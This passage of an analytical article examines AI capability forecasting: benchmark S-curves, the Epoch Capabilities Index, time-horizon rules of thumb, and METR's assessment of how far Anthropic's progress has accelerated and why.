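| MMLU-PRO | Knowledge in many subjects | 56% | Yes |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition maths | 54% | No, it rises |
| MUSR | Reasoning about long stories | 54% | Yes |
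| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% | Yes |

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens of text takes about 10²⁴ operations, and frontier models use far more.

To test the curve's stability, Zhang, Jin and colleagues fitted it to models from one period and checked how many models from the next period fell below it. If the curve still holds, 98% should. On the four stable benchmarks, the actual share was within two percentage points of that. This test can't detect a curve that is far too high, because even if every model fell below it, the share would be only two points above 98%. Their second measure, which also penalises curves that are too high, was stable on the same four benchmarks, so the result seems sound.

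However, compute explains only part of the differences. On later models, the S-curve was off by an average of 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a curve that ignored compute and gave every model the same limit. The tests covered only budgets that appeared in both periods, so they show that the same budget leads to about the same score a few months later, but not what happens with ten times the budget.

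The six benchmarks are the same ones Pimpale and colleagues used for their backtests, and none includes agent tasks. The maths result may still be relevant to agents. Models straight out of pretraining were already close to the limit on knowledge tests but far below it on maths, where the limit also kept rising as developers found better ways to train. A curve for agent benchmarks would probably drift upwards in the same way, and perhaps faster, because programs can grade much agent work, as they can maths. Nobody seems to have fitted such a curve on this scale.

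### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Old benchmarks become too easy, which is a problem for forecasters who want a single measure of ability. Pimpale and colleagues note that the first principal component of a set of benchmark scores stops rising once models master all the benchmarks in the set. A Chatbot Arena rating can keep rising, but it only measures a model relative to the others on the site.

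Epoch AI's index handles this by estimating the difficulty of benchmarks and the ability of models together:

score of model *m* on benchmark *b* = σ( *k*_b · (*E*ₘ − *D*_b) )

*E*ₘ is the model's ability, *D*_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and *k*_b is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Epoch AI chooses these values so that the predicted scores match the published ones as closely as possible. Adding ten to every ability and difficulty would not change the predicted scores, so Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

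Suppose one benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and another 160, both with *k* = 0.2. A model at 130 scores 12% on the first and almost nothing on the second. A model at 150 scores 88% and 12%, and one at 170 scores nearly 100% and 88%. The models at 130 and 170 can't be compared well on either benchmark, because the first is far too easy for the stronger model and the second is far too hard for the weaker one. The model at 150 gets informative scores on both, which helps place the two benchmarks on a common scale. As long as each new benchmark overlaps with older ones in this way, the index can keep rising after scores on the older ones reach their maximum.

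The index inherits the faults of its benchmarks, including wrong tests and memorised answers. Some of the benchmarks are agent tasks, whose scores partly reflect the harness. A single number also hides which abilities improved. If a model gets better at coding but not at handling long documents, the index rises a little, which would mislead someone planning to use the model for long documents.

### Index points and hours

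The rule of thumb that Naam used for OpenAI and Google, a doubling of the 80% time horizon for every five index points, looks like this as an equation:

*h*₈₀ = *h*₀ · 2^((*E* − *E*₀)/5)

where *h*₀ is the 80% horizon of a model whose index score is *E*₀. The frontier has recently risen by about 15 points a year, which means three doublings a year, or one every four months. That is close to the 3.6 months in METR's November 2026 update, a rate that would require nearly 17 points a year.

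A steady rise on the index therefore corresponds to exponential growth in hours, and "faster" means nothing until one says which scale it refers to. An invented series of models shows the difference. The last column uses a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and *k* = 0.2:

| Month | Index | 80% time horizon | Score on a fixed benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 30 min | 50% |
| 4 | 155 | 1 h | 73% |
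| 8 | 160 | 2 h | 88% |
| 12 | 165 | 4 h | 95% |

This progress can correctly be called steady, accelerating or slowing, depending on the measure. It is steady on the index, which gains five points every four months. It is accelerating on the horizon, which gains 30 minutes, then one hour, then two, and slowing on the benchmark, where the score gains 23 points, then 15, then 7.

The rule is weaker evidence than it may appear, because both the index and the horizon have risen over time. Any two quantities that rise over time will correlate, even if one is a poor guide to the other for models released in the same month. People most want to apply the rule to recent models, but these models' horizons are near or beyond the longest tasks that METR's older suite could measure. An error of five index points changes the estimated horizon by a factor of two. The rule also estimates time horizons only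 on benchmark tasks, so it can't show how long a task an agent would finish in daily work.

### More capability without more training compute

Capability does not depend only on raw compute. GPT-5, released six months after GPT-4.5, was much stronger, especially as an agent, yet Epoch AI estimated that it probably used less training compute. OpenAI has not published a figure for either model. GPT-5 was probably stronger because OpenAI put more of its effort into reinforcement learning on a smaller network instead of pretraining a very large one.

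Compute still matters because developers can also apply a better training method to a larger model. But a forecast based on compute alone assumes that methods stay the same, which would explain why release dates did better than compute in Pimpale and colleagues' two-step forecasts.

The distinction also matters for claims that progress has sped up. A company's models could improve faster because the company is buying compute faster, which money and electricity will eventually limit. They could also improve faster because each unit of compute achieves more, and the limits on that are harder to foresee.

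### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR tried to separate these causes at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. Its small team had access to internal data for about 11 weeks, including training compute, staffing and scores for unreleased models, and interviewed around 15 employees. Its main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on this index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The news agency AP quotes METR as saying that Anthropic progressed as much on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before. METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. Training compute can still account for a good part of the progress both before and after October 2025, as long as its growth rate didn't rise enough to explain the speedup.

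The interval describes only the scatter of the data under one method of analysis, so the real uncertainty is larger. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Overall, METR judged the factor to be about two, but would not be surprised if it were 1.3 or 3.

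Adding Anthropic's newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to thezvi. With public models alone, one could still argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and then continued at its old pace. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models, whose training finished between July and October 2026. Outsiders know the internal models only by code names such as "Model 3" and can't test them.

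METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but thinks other causes played a larger part in late 2025. Readers can't see how METR reached this figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and would help other companies speed up too. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had removed material and that METR's conclusions depended on it.

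AP lists two ways METR might have overstated the acceleration. The speed-up might apply only to well-specified tasks that a program or a model can grade, and Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress. METR's team was also somewhat divided. The first caveat matters more for practical value, because AECI comes from benchmarks, and OpenAI's logs show how much worse agents can do on everyday research tasks.

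*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) provides a rough check on the size of the effect. It redraws METR's chart and gives the recent trend as 29 points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15. If five AECI points also went with a doubling of the time horizon, Anthropic's horizons would now double every two months. METR's November figure for the frontier is a doubling every 3.6 months. Either the five-point rule doesn't hold for Anthropic's index, or part of the rise in the index doesn't show up in longer tasks.

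### What caused the acceleration?

Before METR's assessment, Todd had listed less dramatic explanations for the jump with Mythos. It could have been chance, or Anthropic could have been catching up after lagging on Epoch AI's index. Anthropic might also have increased training compute by an unusually large amount for that one model, which cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor. METR's finding on compute is evidence against this last explanation for the year as a whole.

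Training compute is only part of what a company spends, though. According to Naam, economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration, and they leave open how much came from AI. Their view is compatible with METR's result on training compute, because researchers also use compute for experiments that never become part of a released model.

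Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, develops this point with a model from Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

If R&D compute stays on its old path, AI has to make researchers 3.2 times as productive for progress to become 1.9 times as fast. But more productive researchers have more ideas to test, so a company would want to buy more compute for them. If labour and compute grow by the same factor, each only has to grow 1.9 times. Labour then accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, which makes AI's share 44% (55% of METR's 80%). Tadepalli also concludes that AI's share is below half.

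This argument starts from what Anthropic had reason to do rather than from its actual R&D compute, which is not public. The exponents are also assumptions, though Tadepalli says his main result doesn't depend on this particular equation. If Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made its researchers faster, one could count the gain from that compute as an indirect effect of AI. The 80% and 44% figures differ partly because they are answers to different questions.

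*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread by a pseudonymous writer, gives a simpler explanation. The frontier of Epoch AI's index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models began to improve faster, by about the same factor, only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that both companies may have had the same one-time improvement from large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, but Anthropic had it later. This would help explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included, because progress across the industry had already sped up before October 2025.

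The timing doesn't fit this explanation well, because Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. Anthropic may have scaled up the training only later, but the evidence for that would be mainly in the data it redacted. A mixture of causes also fits the data. In dprkay's redrawn chart, a one-time jump with Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one matches the points quite well.

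The explanations predict different trends. If the main cause is a one-time improvement in training methods, the index should keep rising in a straight line at the new rate, as it did at OpenAI after 2024. If the main cause is AI assistance, each stronger model should speed up work on the next, and the line should keep getting steeper. Anthropic's models since October 2025 cover only about a year, which is too short to distinguish a straight line from a gentle curve.
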